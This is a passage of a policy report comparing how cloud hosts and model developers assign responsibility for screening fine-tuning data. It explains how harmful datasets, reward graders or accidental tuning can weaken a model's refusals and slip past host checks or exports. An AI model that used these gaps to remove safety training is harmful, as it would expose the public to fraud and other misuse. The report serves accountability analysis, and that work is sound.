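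The opposite error, accepting a harmful dataset, may matter more to the public. Microsoft's four categories do not specifically include fraud, malicious software or invasion of privacy. A dataset of polite, accurate instructions for defrauding pensioners might contain no violence, hate, sexual content or self-harm. It could pass the data check, and the resulting model could also pass the later test if the simulated conversations covered only those four categories. By comparison, Qi and colleagues tested eleven kinds of prohibited use.

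The published list may be incomplete. In another copy of its instruction file, Microsoft (2026) lists a "content safety block at deployment", attributes it to training data dense in personal information, and suggests removing the "problematic document types". Personal information isn't one of the four categories, so Microsoft may run additional tests or its filters may react to such data for some other reason.

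A data check could miss harm in reinforcement fine-tuning, where a grader scores the model's answers and training favours those that score well. A customer could combine harmless questions with a grader that rewards harmful answers. Only inspecting the grader or testing the trained model could then reveal the harm. The 2025 description of Microsoft's safety evaluations does not mention graders.

### Which models the evaluations cover

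In 2025 Microsoft named GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 as the models it evaluated, and labelled the feature a preview. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* (copy of May 2026) lists eleven models that customers can tune in Foundry, and GPT-4 is no longer among them.

| Models | Developer | Status of tuning, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and its mini version; GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions; o4-mini | OpenAI | Generally available |
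| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Private preview |
| gpt-oss-20b (open weights) | OpenAI | Public preview |
| Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (open weights) | Mistral, Alibaba, Meta | Public preview |

There is good evidence that Microsoft still evaluates tuned OpenAI models. Microsoft's April 2026 transparency note describes the checks on training and outputs, with the same fixed thresholds. In May, Microsoft wrote that when a customer pauses a job, a deployable copy of the partly trained model becomes available once "safety evaluations are complete". The June script for failed data checks suggests that Microsoft also still screens datasets.

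It is less clear exactly which models the evaluations cover. Microsoft says they address the risks of "advanced fine-tuned models" but does not define "advanced" or list the models. It also does not say whether it tests every version of a model that a job produces. When a job finishes, Microsoft makes the three most recent versions available to deploy, but the 2025 description refers only to testing "the resulting model".

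It is also unclear whether the evaluations are still a preview. In its April note, Microsoft neither calls them a preview nor says that the preview has ended. That same month, Open Skill Index, a third-party directory, listed the safety-evaluation page under the documentation for Foundry (classic), the older version of the platform. The label matters because Microsoft (copy of May 2026) warns that previews come without a service-level agreement (a contractual promise about performance) and may have limited capabilities.

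For open-weight models, Microsoft's documents describe no screening of training data for harmful content. The automatic checks that Microsoft lists for uploaded files cover file format, text encoding and size. This list is weak evidence that the data goes unscreened, because it also applies to OpenAI models, whose data Microsoft does screen. The statement about evaluating paused jobs does not settle the question either, since customers can pause jobs only for "OpenAI models". It is unclear whether that phrase includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI developed but Microsoft groups with the open-source models.

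The guide to tuning open and partner models in Foundry (classic) is more informative, because it follows a job from preparing the data to using the model. Microsoft describes no check for harmful content in the dataset and no safety test before deployment. Its safeguard is a filter on prompts and answers once the model is in use, and customers can opt out of it when they deploy to real-time endpoints. The guide covers other companies' models and Microsoft's own Phi models. Microsoft both develops and hosts Phi, so it could not leave the missing check to a separate developer.

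Microsoft's privacy terms for these models promise the customer exclusive use of the tuned model, encryption and the right to delete the model (*Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, copy of October 2024). Microsoft also says it will not use the training data to improve other models unless the customer directs it to. It repeated these promises in June 2026. The 2024 text mentions screening prompts and outputs for harmful content, but not screening training data.

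Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) presents fine-tuning of "OpenAI and open models" as a single service with Azure's security and governance, and does not mention the safety evaluations. Customers could easily assume that the same safeguards apply to all the models. Microsoft documents no post-training test for small open models, the kind used in most of the research showing that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals.

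Screening at Microsoft would do little to stop deliberate misuse of open models, because a determined person can download the weights and tune them elsewhere. This is one argument for checking open models less strictly, but it doesn't apply to customers who weaken a model by accident, since they would want to know and have no reason to avoid a test.

### What an outsider could verify

Microsoft's description gives outsiders more to check than AWS's does. Microsoft commits to evaluating the data and the model, while AWS mostly says what it "may" do. Microsoft also specifies the categories and the consequences of failure. If a customer showed that an extremely violent dataset had passed, Microsoft would struggle to reconcile that with its description.

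Less extreme cases would be harder to judge because the severity threshold is secret, so Microsoft could say that any dataset it accepted fell below it. Microsoft has not published how often its checks wrongly accept or reject a dataset, or how many jobs fail. It keeps only the verdict, which protects customers' privacy but prevents an auditor from examining the scores behind an old decision. The auditor would have to repeat the test, which would require the customer's permission to use the model. Because Microsoft keeps the verdicts, it could publish the number of models it had blocked without revealing anyone's data.

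In its compliance overview, Microsoft lists accountability among its principles and says "We're accountable for how our technology operates and affects the world". It says a board committee, a Responsible AI Council led by two senior executives, and an Office of Responsible AI oversee this work. All three are internal, so they can hold Microsoft's engineers to account but do not provide the outside forum that public accountability requires. Microsoft also says it adapts its practices in response to feedback from customers, regulators and civil society, but it does not commit to answering them. It describes no way for a person harmed by a customer's tuned model to ask why that model passed.

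## Google Cloud: one account of Google's training data and another of the customer's

Google trains the Gemini models, runs customers' fine-tuning jobs on them and serves the tuned models. The hosting service was called Vertex AI until April 2026, when Google Cloud changed the name in its terms to Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google has published an account of how it removes harmful material from Gemini's own training data, but its guidance on customers' tuning data covers other problems.

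### Two halves of one control

The contrast is clearest in *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Beanish, 2025), a technical paper from Google that explains how to apply the company's Secure AI Framework. The framework lists 15 risks to AI systems and the measures, or "controls", that reduce them. The paper follows the shared-responsibility model and divides each control into "What we do", which covers protections that customers get without configuring anything, and "What you should consider", which covers measures left to the customer. It describes the customer's measures as "optional services, tools, and configurations" but also says that customers "should implement" them, which places them somewhere between advice and a duty.

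One control, "Training Data Sanitization", means finding poisoned or sensitive data in training and evaluation datasets and removing or repairing it. The two halves treat different kinds of content:

| Content | Google's data for Gemini | Customer's tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or toxic | Google filters it out | No tool named |
| Biased | Google filters it out | No tool named |
| Sensitive, such as health records | Google filters it out | Sensitive Data Protection (optional) |
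| Poisoned | Not named separately | Dataplex quality checks (optional) |

The control's definition doesn't mention harmful content. Google goes beyond that definition in its account of its own training data, but not in its account of the customer's. Under this control, Google neither offers to screen a customer's dataset for harmful content nor advises the customer to do so.

The two tools would be poor substitutes. Sensitive Data Protection finds personal, financial and health information and can mask it. In a file of instructions for defrauding pensioners, it would mask the pensioners' names and leave the instructions intact. Dataplex, a data-management service, can alert a customer when the distribution of values in a dataset shifts or the number of empty fields jumps. If an intruder added fifty very long examples to a file of short ones, a check on length might detect the change. But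 if the customer wrote all the examples itself in a consistent format, Dataplex would find no anomaly, even if every example was harmful.

Curry and Beanish say that Google's own filtering gives customers a "sanitized baseline" for fine-tuning. Customers benefit because the base model has learned from less harmful material, but they then train it on their own examples. Qi and colleagues showed that further training can weaken a model's refusals.

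Google already sells a service, Model Armor, that screens prompts and answers for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous topics. The paper also suggests having a small Gemini model judge whether a prompt violates a safety policy. A customer could presumably do the missing check by running its training examples through either one. But Curry and Beanish recommend them for models in use, so the maker of the school tutor might screen what students type without screening the examples used to train the tutor.

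Harmful content is within the paper's scope. Google mentions harmful and toxic material when describing its own data, and the paper covers harmful content again in its controls on prompts and answers. This makes the subject's absence from the advice on tuning data harder to explain. The control's narrow definition would make sense if the paper were only about security and harm to outsiders belonged elsewhere.

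### Whether a tuning customer is a "Model Creator"

Curry and Beanish assign Training Data Sanitization to "Model Creators", but they assign some other controls, such as keeping an inventory of models and data, to both "Model Creators and Model Consumers". A customer who tunes a model is therefore responsible for Training Data Sanitization only if the customer counts as a Model Creator.

The paper's wording favours "creator". It is written for businesses that "consume" Google's models or "create" new ones, and it lists fine-tuning as a way of creating them. It also addresses its advice on sanitization to customers who are "training or fine-tuning AI models". Google is the creator of Gemini and the customer is the creator of the tuned version, so each would clean the data for its own model, which matches the division into two halves. Even so, the customer would have to look only for poisoned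 and sensitive data, because the definition covers nothing else.

In practice, the label fits a tuning customer less well than an organisation that trains a model from scratch. Such an organisation controls the data, the training method and the finished weights, while a customer tuning Gemini supplies examples and chooses a few settings. Google Cloud says in its overview of supervised fine-tuning (copy of December 2025) that it stores the "transformed dataset" and the tuned model in the region where the job runs. Google's software therefore reads and converts the customer's file before training on it.

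Neither label describes a company that runs training on someone else's data. Google appears in this control as the creator of Gemini and a seller of tools, but not as the host of the customer's training job. A host is well placed to screen datasets because every file passes through its systems, but the paper gives it no role in the control.

### Shared responsibility and shared fate on Vertex AI

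Google Cloud's *Vertex AI shared responsibility*, last updated on 3 September 2025, lists three duties for Google and five for the customer.

| Party | Duty | Bearing on the content of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Protect data centres, networks and applications | None |
| Google | Secure the platform and respond to security incidents | None |
| Google | Comply with data protection laws | Personal data only |
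| Customer | Use current versions of Google's prebuilt software images | None |
| Customer | Control access to its data and services | Affects who can change a file, not what its owner puts in it |
| Customer | Secure its applications and test them for vulnerabilities | None |
| Customer | Monitor its applications for security incidents and report them as necessary | Might reveal tampering |
| Customer | Comply with the laws that apply to its use | Covers content that is illegal to hold or use |

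Only the last duty could cover harmful content in general, and only where a law applies. A customer that uploaded illegal images would clearly breach it, but the tutoring firm would not, since its data was harmless and it might know of no law requiring it to test the model's refusals afterward.

AWS and Microsoft make customers responsible for their data in such broad terms that it is unclear whether this includes the data's content. Google's list is narrower and makes customers responsible for *access* to their data. It does not show that either party agreed to judge the training examples.

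The page ends with a link to Google's general account of shared responsibility and "shared fate". Google uses "shared fate" to mean a closer partnership in which the provider helps customers meet their responsibilities, for example with secure default settings and ready-made configurations. The idea responds to a common complaint about shared responsibility, that a provider can assign responsibilities to customers and then leave them to struggle without help.

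Shared fate does not oblige Google to screen tuning data for harmful content unless Google specifies such a duty, which it does not do on the Vertex AI page. It could still support an argument for screening, because Google's reputation may suffer along with the customer's if a tuned model hurts someone. But for tuning data, the help that Curry and Beanish describe is mainly tools for managing access, personal information and data quality.

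### What Google checks during a tuning job

Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* (copy of 29 July 2026) gives step-by-step instructions. The customer selects a Gemini model and a region, chooses settings such as the number of passes through the data, uploads a file of examples and clicks "Start Tuning". When training ends, the status changes to "Succeeded" and the customer can try the model on a chat page. Google's sample code prompts the model to explain why the sky is blue.

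Google's instructions do not mention a search for harmful content before training or a safety test before the customer can use the model. OpenAI's log for the Canadian researchers recorded a safety test, and Microsoft describes both steps for OpenAI models on Azure. Google may run similar checks without documenting them, but it does not promise to do so in these instructions.

Google runs some kind of check on the training file. In *Vertex AI tuning job for gemini 2.0stuck at running for 16 hours*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer asked about a job with only 30 examples. A reply described the job as stuck in a "Validating dataset" stage and suggested checking the logs for validation, formatting, permission or timeout problems. This sounds like a test of whether the software can read the file. A content filter could run at the same stage, but nothing in the reply suggests one.

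The published limits on datasets also concern only the data's form. For Gemini 2.5 models, the December 2025 overview allows up to 10 million text examples, each of up to 131,072 tokens, in a file of up to 1 gigabyte. Google Cloud's *Tuning API*, a reference page for programmers from the same month, lists the settings a program can send with a job. These cover training, storage, encryption and optional evaluation, and none enables a check for harmful data.

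Google Cloud's *Prepare supervised fine-tuning data for Gemini models* (copy of January 2026) recommends starting with 100 examples, says that quality matters far more than quantity, and asks for outputs that represent "the correct answers or outcomes". A harmful answer can still be correct for the customer's task, so accurate instructions for fraud would meet this standard.

#### Scores that measure learning rather than safety

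During training Google reports two main measures of progress. The loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the customer's examples. The token accuracy is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly:

accuracy = tokens that match the example ÷ tokens predicted

If the model predicts 900 of 1,000 tokens as they appear in the file, its accuracy is 0.9. Both measures treat the customer's answers as correct. If those answers are harmful, a rising score means the model is getting better at reproducing them. Even when the answers are harmless, as in the tutoring firm's case, a high score doesn't show whether the model refuses harmful requests unless some of the examples test that. Customers can add a separate validation dataset, but they write that too, so it has the same limitation.

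Google also offers an optional evaluation, still labelled a preview, that runs automatically after tuning. The customer writes the instructions for scoring the model's answers. Google's example scores fluency from 0 ("not fluent at all") to 1 ("very fluent"). A customer could make this a full post-training evaluation for safety by requesting a safety rating instead and supplying questions likely to expose a problem.

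But the customer has to think of, design and pay for this test, since Google bills these evaluations as ordinary batch jobs. Google mentions no score that would prevent the customer from using the model. Curry and Beanish also point customers to guidance on adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers) and to Vertex AI Pipelines, which can repeat such tests and start retraining if the results are poor. All of this could help the tutoring firm, but a customer who wanted to remove the refusals would not run the tests.

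#### A legitimate need for harmful examples

Google might hesitate to reject every dataset that contains harmful material, since one of the uses it suggests for tuning requires such material. Google Cloud's *Image tuning* (copy of August 2025) proposes tuning Gemini to "detect and flag inappropriate or harmful content in images", and a customer would need harmful images to teach the model what to flag. A filter that judged only the images would block this use, much as Microsoft's filter blocked Ayala's text classifier.

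Google could accommodate these customers by checking the answers their data would train the model to give, or by approving exceptions. So although the moderation case is a good argument against a crude filter, it is a weak argument against screening altogether.

### Filters and monitoring after tuning

Google's more detailed safety rules apply to models in use. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* (copy of July 2026) describes filters that examine prompts and answers. Some are permanent, including one against child sexual abuse material, but customers can adjust those for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, which includes help in obtaining harmful goods or services.

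For Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, the adjustable filters are off by default, although one example on the same page still gives a stricter default. Google says that advanced models "are designed to generate safe responses even without filters". This is a reasonable claim about the model as Google trained it, but it is less certain after fine-tuning, which may weaken the model's own refusals.

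A tutoring firm that kept the default setting could lose part of the model's built-in protection through tuning and have no adjustable filter turned on. The filter page does not mention tuned models, so the firm would not learn there that tuning is a new reason to turn the filters on. Google's general safety overview for Gemini recommends regular safety evaluations but doesn't connect them to tuning either, at least in a Google Cloud copy from July 2026.

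By contrast, Google sometimes encourages customers to tune models. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI* (copy of September 2026) says that models for specialised, complex uses "should be tuned on domain-specific data". It also requires people to supervise the model where its use could materially affect individual rights. That supervision could catch some harmful answers, but only after the model has begun producing them.

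According to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* (copy of 23 November 2026), Google uses automated classifiers to look for signs of abuse on most Gemini models. If they find something suspicious, Google may store the customer's prompts for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read the flagged ones and ask the customer to explain. Google may suspend or close the account if the customer does not correct the problem or if the abuse is severe or repeated.

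Customers who have signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement, rather than accepting the standard online terms, are exempt from this prompt logging by default. If such a customer's tuned model began to help with fraud, the classifiers might flag the activity, but Google's staff would ordinarily have no stored prompts to examine. Google applies the monitoring to its "Generative AI Services". Google does not mention tuned Gemini models, but the term probably includes them.

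The rules are stricter for certain models:

- For a version of Gemini 4 Argon labelled "Cyber Permissive", Google may store prompts and answers for up to 30 days, inside the customer's own environment.
- For Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models and several of OpenAI's GPT models, Google stores all prompts and answers for up to 30 days, unless the developer has approved an exemption. Google and the developers analyse them with automated tools.

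Google updates these rules quickly. A copy from 25 August 2026 had no rules for the Argon model, no OpenAI models on the stricter list, and a form for opting out of ordinary prompt logging. By November, Google had added the new models and removed the form. It did not mention tuning datasets in either version.

Privacy commitments do not explain the omission. In *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* (copy of October 2026), Google promises not to train models on a customer's data without permission or instruction. Like AWS's zero operator access, that promise would not prevent an automated scan for harmful content.

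### Google as both developer and host

Google's documentation only partly specifies who is responsible for the content of tuning data. The label "Model Creator" points to the customer, but only for poisoned and sensitive data. Customers must also follow Google's Acceptable Use Policy and Prohibited Use Policy, which Google enforces through its abuse monitoring.

Google's summary of changes to its terms lists two that could affect who is responsible for harmful training data. In October 2024, Google added a section on "Generative AI Safety and Abuse" to the part on suspending customers. On 29 May 2026, it replaced the term "Fine-Tuned Google Model" with "Modified Google Model" and revised the definition. The summary doesn't include either definition, so it is unclear from the summary whether anyone's duties changed.

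Google says it filters harmful material from Gemini's training data, but these documents contain no such statement about the customer's data. They also describe no consequence for a harmful dataset. The warnings and suspensions Google describes are for abuse of a model in use, so a customer could presumably finish tuning before they applied.

These documents give an outsider little basis for judging Google. Google could accept an extremely violent dataset without contradicting anything in them. Its claims about its own data are also hard to verify, because Curry and Beanish call the filtering "extensive" without saying how much material it removes or how often it misses some.

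Because Google both develops Gemini and hosts the tuning, it can screen more easily than a host that tunes another company's model, as AWS does with Claude 3 Haiku. Google knows how it trained Gemini to refuse, has software that reads the dataset, and serves the tuned model. It could run the same safety tests before and after tuning and tell the customer how the results differed. It already employs teams that attack its base models to find weaknesses. Curry and Beanish describe that work under "What we do" but put the equivalent tests for tuned models under "What you should consider".

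## Nscale and other hosts that publish a responsibility table

Nscale, a British cloud company, fine-tunes other companies' open-weight models. Its published responsibility table has a separate column for fine-tuning and a row for the content of training data. Nscale explicitly makes the customer responsible for that content but doesn't state who must check it. AWS, Microsoft and Google don't specify whether a customer's responsibility for data means securing a file or judging the examples in it.

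Nscale launched its fine-tuning service in July 2025, according to its *Changelog*. Its customer guide, *Fine Tuning*, listed ten models available through the service, from Meta, Mistral AI, DeepSeek and Qwen, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

Nscale took its fine-tuning service offline on 20 May 2026 to prepare a new version. Nscale's *Deprecations* (copy of July 2026) lists contacting support as the only alternative. The responsibility table still had its fine-tuning column on 30 June, although customers could no longer use the service. Nscale may divide the duties differently when the service returns.

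### How Nscale divides the duties

These are the rows of Nscale's *Shared Responsibility Model* (copy of 30 June 2026) that matter most for harmful training data. "Datasets" is Nscale's separate service for uploading and storing training files.

| Duty | Fine-tuning | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Training data content & quality | Customer | Customer |
| Fine-tuning job configuration | Customer | Not applicable |
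| Regulatory & legal compliance | Customer | Customer |
| Incident response & notification | Shared | Shared |
| Base model weights & updates | Nscale | Not applicable |
| Fine-tuning compute & runtime | Nscale | Not applicable |
| Dataset storage & integrity | Nscale | Nscale |

Nscale defines its own duties more strictly than the customer's. It "implements, operates, and assures" the controls in its part of the table, while customers "configure, supply, or operate" theirs. A customer who uploads a file of instructions for fraud meets this definition simply by supplying the training data. No row in the table assigns anyone to screen the data or test the tuned model.

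The table also divides responsibility between only two parties. Nscale lists the base model's weights as its own duty, although Meta and the other developers trained them. Nscale can reasonably promise to provide the right version of a model and keep the file intact. But it had no part in the safety training, and it doesn't explain whether "assures" covers how well a model refuses harmful requests. The table has no row for the tuned model's weights, so if the maker of the school tutor found that tuning had weakened the model's refusals, it couldn't tell from the table who was responsible.

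Nscale's table lists incidents as a shared responsibility. Nscale says it provides "the underlying capability" for shared duties and that customers must use it correctly, but it does not specify whether a harmful answer from a tuned model counts as an incident or whether the term covers only failures and security breaches.

### Being unable to look and choosing not to

Nscale says it does not take on the customer's duties because it "has no visibility into the substance of these decisions" and "cannot assume responsibility for them". Its own instructions show that, for training data, this lack of visibility is not a technical limit.

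Customers upload their files to Nscale, which stores them. Nscale's *Datasets* requires a spreadsheet-like file with a column of answers and, optionally, a column of prompts. If the customer supplies no validation file, Nscale's software picks 1% of the training data at random and uses it to evaluate the model. One score that it reports is perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text:

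perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(*t*ᵢ))

*N* is the number of tokens, and *p*(*t*ᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The software must read the customer's text to calculate perplexity.

Nscale also says it has "no visibility" into job configuration, which it must receive to run the job. Some of these settings affect how dangerous a dataset is. By default, Nscale trains the model to predict the prompts as well as the answers. With a dataset for a violence classifier like Ayala's, this would train the model to reproduce the violent passages. Another setting would train it only to label them. Someone judging the dataset would therefore need both the file and the settings Nscale receives.

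"Substance" may instead refer to the customer's reasons. Nscale could see a violent passage in a file without knowing whether the customer wanted to generate violence or detect it. That would be a good reason to ask the customer before rejecting the file, but a weaker reason not to inspect files at all, since the purpose of many harmful examples, such as step-by-step instructions for defrauding pensioners, would be fairly clear from the text.

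A host would be technically unable to inspect a dataset only if it couldn't read the text even during training, and Nscale describes no such arrangement. Computacenter's *AI Platform As A Service on Nscale Sovereign AI Cloud*, a reseller's listing on a British government marketplace, says that Nscale encrypts each customer's storage separately and that only Nscale operates the internal storage systems. Separate encryption keeps customers from reading one another's files, but the listing doesn't say that customers hold the only keys. The listing covers Nscale's wider platform, so it may not describe the fine-tuning service exactly.

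A promise not to look is different, because the host still could. AWS's zero operator access comes close to such a promise for its staff, but it doesn't rule out automated scans. In March 2025 Nscale promised customers of its inference service, which runs finished models, that it would "never log or train on user prompts or outputs". That promise did not cover fine-tuning datasets. Nscale declines responsibility for the contents of training data, but it has neither shown that it is unable to look at the data nor promised that it won't.

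This distinction affects what outsiders could reasonably ask of a host. If a host cannot read the data, that fully explains why it missed a harmful dataset, and the question becomes whether it should test the tuned model instead. A host that has promised not to look has chosen to protect its customers' privacy at some risk to other people's safety, and outsiders can dispute that choice. A host that can read the data and has made no such promise could start scanning datasets without breaking any commitment.

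### What Nscale's usage policy adds

Nscale's *Acceptable Use Policy* fits poorly with the claim of no visibility. It states that Nscale may monitor customers' use of the platform to verify compliance, and may remove, block or modify offending content. Modifying content would be hard without being able to read it.

The rules cover harmful training data well. Customers may not store content that incites violence, promotes terrorism or encourages harm to people because of characteristics such as race or religion. They also may not use the platform to facilitate fraud or train AI applications designed for harassment. The storage ban has no stated exception for moderation, so a customer with Ayala's purpose might need to ask Nscale for permission.

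Nscale can suspend a customer even for an unintentional violation, and it can report suspected crimes to the authorities. Unless the law requires an investigation, Nscale reserves the right to investigate but accepts no obligation to, and it makes any investigation conditional on actual knowledge or reasonable grounds. A host that never examines datasets will seldom get such knowledge or grounds from the dataset itself.

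Outside reports could fill part of that gap. Nscale allows "any person" to report a violation, including people who have no contract with it, and says "We will investigate such reports". This is more than AWS offers people harmed by a tuned model. But Nscale adds that nothing in the policy obliges it to act on any particular violation, and it doesn't promise to tell the person who reported it what it found.

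Acting on a report could come too late, because Nscale customers could download a model's weights once a job was complete, or send them to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The job statuses were queued, running, completed and failed, with no stage for a safety test before export. Nscale's abuse monitoring would not cover a model running on someone else's machines, so the best opportunity to stop a harmful model was before or during training.

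Some customers would also lose very little if they were suspended. When Nscale announced the service, it offered new users $5 of free credit without requiring a credit card (Bathurst, 2025, *Introducing Nscale Fine-tuning*). Jobs cost at least $2, so a new user could run two small jobs before paying anything.

### GreenNode shares the tuning but not the content

GreenNode, a cloud company that rents out AI hardware in South-East Asia, also divides duties in a table. Its *AI Platform – Shared Responsibility Model* lists "Model Tuning" as shared and assigns "Data & Content" and "Legal & Content Compliance" to the customer.

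GreenNode explains how it and the customer divide some shared duties. For software containers, for example, the customer configures the application and GreenNode maintains the system that runs it. For tuning, which is also shared, GreenNode says only that both parties "tune models efficiently". Efficiency concerns speed and cost, so GreenNode could do its share by providing fast, reliable machines without examining a dataset.

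GreenNode also expects customers to tune models with "valid datasets". Its instructions suggest that "valid" refers to the data's format rather than to whether the data is harmful. *Create a tuning job* describes an optional step in which the customer uploads a sample dataset "to verify its format", though a sample might not represent the whole file. *Prepare Dataset for Model Tuning* likewise explains how to arrange messages in the file.

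GreenNode also offers reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses an extra dataset to train a second model that scores the main model's answers. A check limited to the main examples could miss harm that enters through the scoring, as with the graders in Microsoft's reinforcement fine-tuning. GreenNode's table treats tuning as one item, without distinguishing between these datasets.

GreenNode takes sole responsibility for "Monitoring & Incident Response", whereas Nscale shares incident response with the customer. GreenNode describes this work as monitoring the health of its systems and responding to incidents, and doesn't mention monitoring for misuse of a tuned model.

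### Oracle's answers on data handling

Oracle's *Data Handling in Generative AI* uses questions and answers instead of a responsibility table, and most of it concerns who can obtain the training data and how long it is kept. The customer stores and manages the training file in its own part of Oracle's cloud. Oracle uses the data only to build that customer's model, deletes its working copy when the job ends, and does not share the data or the model with developers such as Cohere and Meta.

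These promises all protect the customer, and they are useful to a hospital with confidential records. Oracle doesn't say whether anyone checks the data for harmful content. It also doesn't promise not to check, since it could scan the data during a job and still delete it afterward. Oracle encrypts the file with its own keys by default and lets customers add theirs, but the training software still needs readable text.

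Quick deletion of training data makes later investigation harder. If a tuned model began helping people commit fraud, Oracle would have no copy of the data to examine, and the customer might have deleted the original. Oracle could keep a record of whether the data had passed a check, as Microsoft does, without keeping the data, but it describes no such check. Oracle's *Training Data Requirements in Generative AI* (copy of April 2025) sets a file format and a minimum of 32 examples.

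### Nebius makes the customer solely responsible

Nebius, a Dutch company that hosts models on its Token Factory platform, assigns responsibility for training data by contract. Its *Terms of Service* make customers "solely responsible" for ensuring that their datasets comply with the law and the agreement. Since the agreement forbids using the service to harm third parties, this duty covers more than keeping the data secure. Customers must also follow the model developer's licence, and Nebius disclaims responsibility for what tuned models produce.

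Nebius reserves a broad right to screen, remove or delete "Inputs and Outputs", for any reason and without notice. But the contract defines inputs as what the customer submits to prompt a model, and defines datasets separately. Nebius may use datasets "only for the purpose of Fine-Tuning or Distillation" (distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one). Under a strict reading, this restriction could prevent Nebius from scanning a dataset for harmful content.

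Nebius probably wrote the restriction to reassure customers that it would not train other models on their data. It could argue that a safety check is part of providing fine-tuning. A customer could still cite the restriction to object to a scan, so Nebius would do better to name screening as a permitted use. Nebius' *How to create a dataset for fine-tuning* gives a file format and a 5-gigabyte limit.

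Nebius verifies customers' identities when they join, according to its *Privacy Policy*. This could deter some deliberate misuse and makes it harder for a suspended customer to return under another name.

### What the four hosts commit to

The table gives each host's answers to the four questions about responsibility, checks, consequences and outside scrutiny, based on the documents above.

| Host | Responsible for content | Stated check for harmful training data | Consequence of harmful data | What outsiders can verify |
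|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nscale | Customer | None | Possible removal, suspension or report to authorities | No published results or audit of screening |
| GreenNode | Customer | None; optional format check | None stated | No published results or audit of screening |
| Oracle | Not stated; customer manages the data | None | None stated | No published results or audit of screening |
| Nebius | Customer, "solely" | None | Possible suspension or deletion of the tuned model | No published results or audit of screening |

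Researchers could try to fill the last column themselves, but some contracts discourage it. Nebius forbids customers to "engage in competitive analysis or benchmarking". The word "competitive" may limit the ban to commercial rivals, but researchers can't be sure. Nscale requires written consent for security research on its platform. AWS, by contrast, lets customers test its services and publish the results under certain conditions.

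Nscale's export feature would have made it easier for an independent laboratory to test how tuning on harmless data changed a model's refusals. A customer could have downloaded the tuned model and given it to the laboratory, which could have compared its refusals with the original model's without access to Nscale's systems. As at AWS, the same test with harmful data could have broken the host's rules.

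## What model developers ask of hosts and tuning customers

Hosts often refer customers to the model developer's terms. For example, Databricks, a data company that hosts models including Llama and Claude, links to the developers' licences and policies and tells customers, "You are responsible for ensuring compliance". Those terms could settle who must screen training data by assigning the job to the host, the customer or the developer.

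A developer can respond to a risk by forbidding a use, such as training a model to commit fraud, by advising a safeguard, such as testing a tuned model before release, or by promising to perform a safeguard itself. A ban lets the developer act against offenders but doesn't commit anyone to looking for them, and customers can ignore advice. Only a promise specifies who will do the work, so outsiders can compare it with what the company does.

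### Meta's bans and advice for Llama

Meta releases the weights of its Llama models under its own licences. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* and the *Llama 3.2 Community License* both require users to obey the law and Meta's acceptable use policy. Under the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, users agree not to use the model, "or allow others to use" it, for purposes such as violence, fraud and writing malicious software. They also agree not to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures".

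Someone who tuned Llama on harmful data to remove its refusals would break that last rule, but the maker of the school tutor would not, because it would have weakened the refusals by accident. Meta also requires companies that build on Llama to tell their end users about any "known dangers" of their AI systems. But a firm that never tests its tuned model may not know of any dangers, and so may have nothing to disclose.

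The policy does not mention hosts, though its ban on allowing others to misuse Llama could apply to them. If a host knew that a customer was tuning Llama for fraud and ran the job anyway, Meta could argue that the host had allowed it. The argument would be weaker against a host that had never looked at the training file, and Meta does not require hosts to look. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* (copy of August 2026) lists AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle among Llama's hosts and notes that they "may have additional terms".

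Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) is for companies that build products with Llama. It calls them "developers", but in hosted fine-tuning they are the tuning customers. The guide makes them responsible for assessing their product's risks and "applying best practices to ensure safety". It tells them to start with a "clean dataset", but the cleaning it describes is mostly technical, such as handling special characters and removing unnecessary information.

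In the same guide, Meta suggests examining training data for bias, but warns that it "may not always be optimal to filter out all problematic content" because filtering can have unintended effects on the model's performance and on later safety measures. For example, a dataset that teaches a model to refuse might pair requests for help with fraud with polite refusals. A filter that deleted every example containing a harmful request would delete those refusals too. This is a good reason to judge the request and the answer together, but it doesn't justify keeping examples in which the model helps with the fraud. Meta was also writing mainly about bias, so the warning is not advice to leave instructions for crimes in a dataset.

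Meta later updated this advice for Llama 4 and renamed it the Developer Use Guide. Meta still only "recommends following" the guide on the web page for its *Responsible Use Guide* (copy of April 2026). Meta's *Developer use guide resources* (copy of May 2026) describes preparing data as instructing annotators, the people who write or label examples, and attending to privacy, quality and bias. It lists 13 kinds of harm that a product's content policy might cover, including non-violent crimes and self-harm, and tells customers to specify which policy categories their annotators should use. A customer could use the resulting labels to find and remove harmful examples, but Meta does not include that step.

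Meta also supplies Llama Guard, a free model that classifies text by type of harm and could do some of this work. Meta's *Llama Protections* recommends "thorough checking and filtering of all inputs to and outputs from LLMs". That recommendation applies to models in use, but a customer or host could also run training examples through Llama Guard.

Describing its general approach in 2024, Meta said that only the model's provider can carry out some safety measures effectively, while others work only in a particular application. Screening a tuning dataset fits neither group well. Meta never receives the dataset, and a customer who wants a harmful model has no reason to screen it. The host has the dataset and a reason to check it, but Meta's explanation covers only the model's provider and the application's maker.

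### What OpenAI tested before it released gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and a separate usage policy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals or "directly optimize for harm", and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access.

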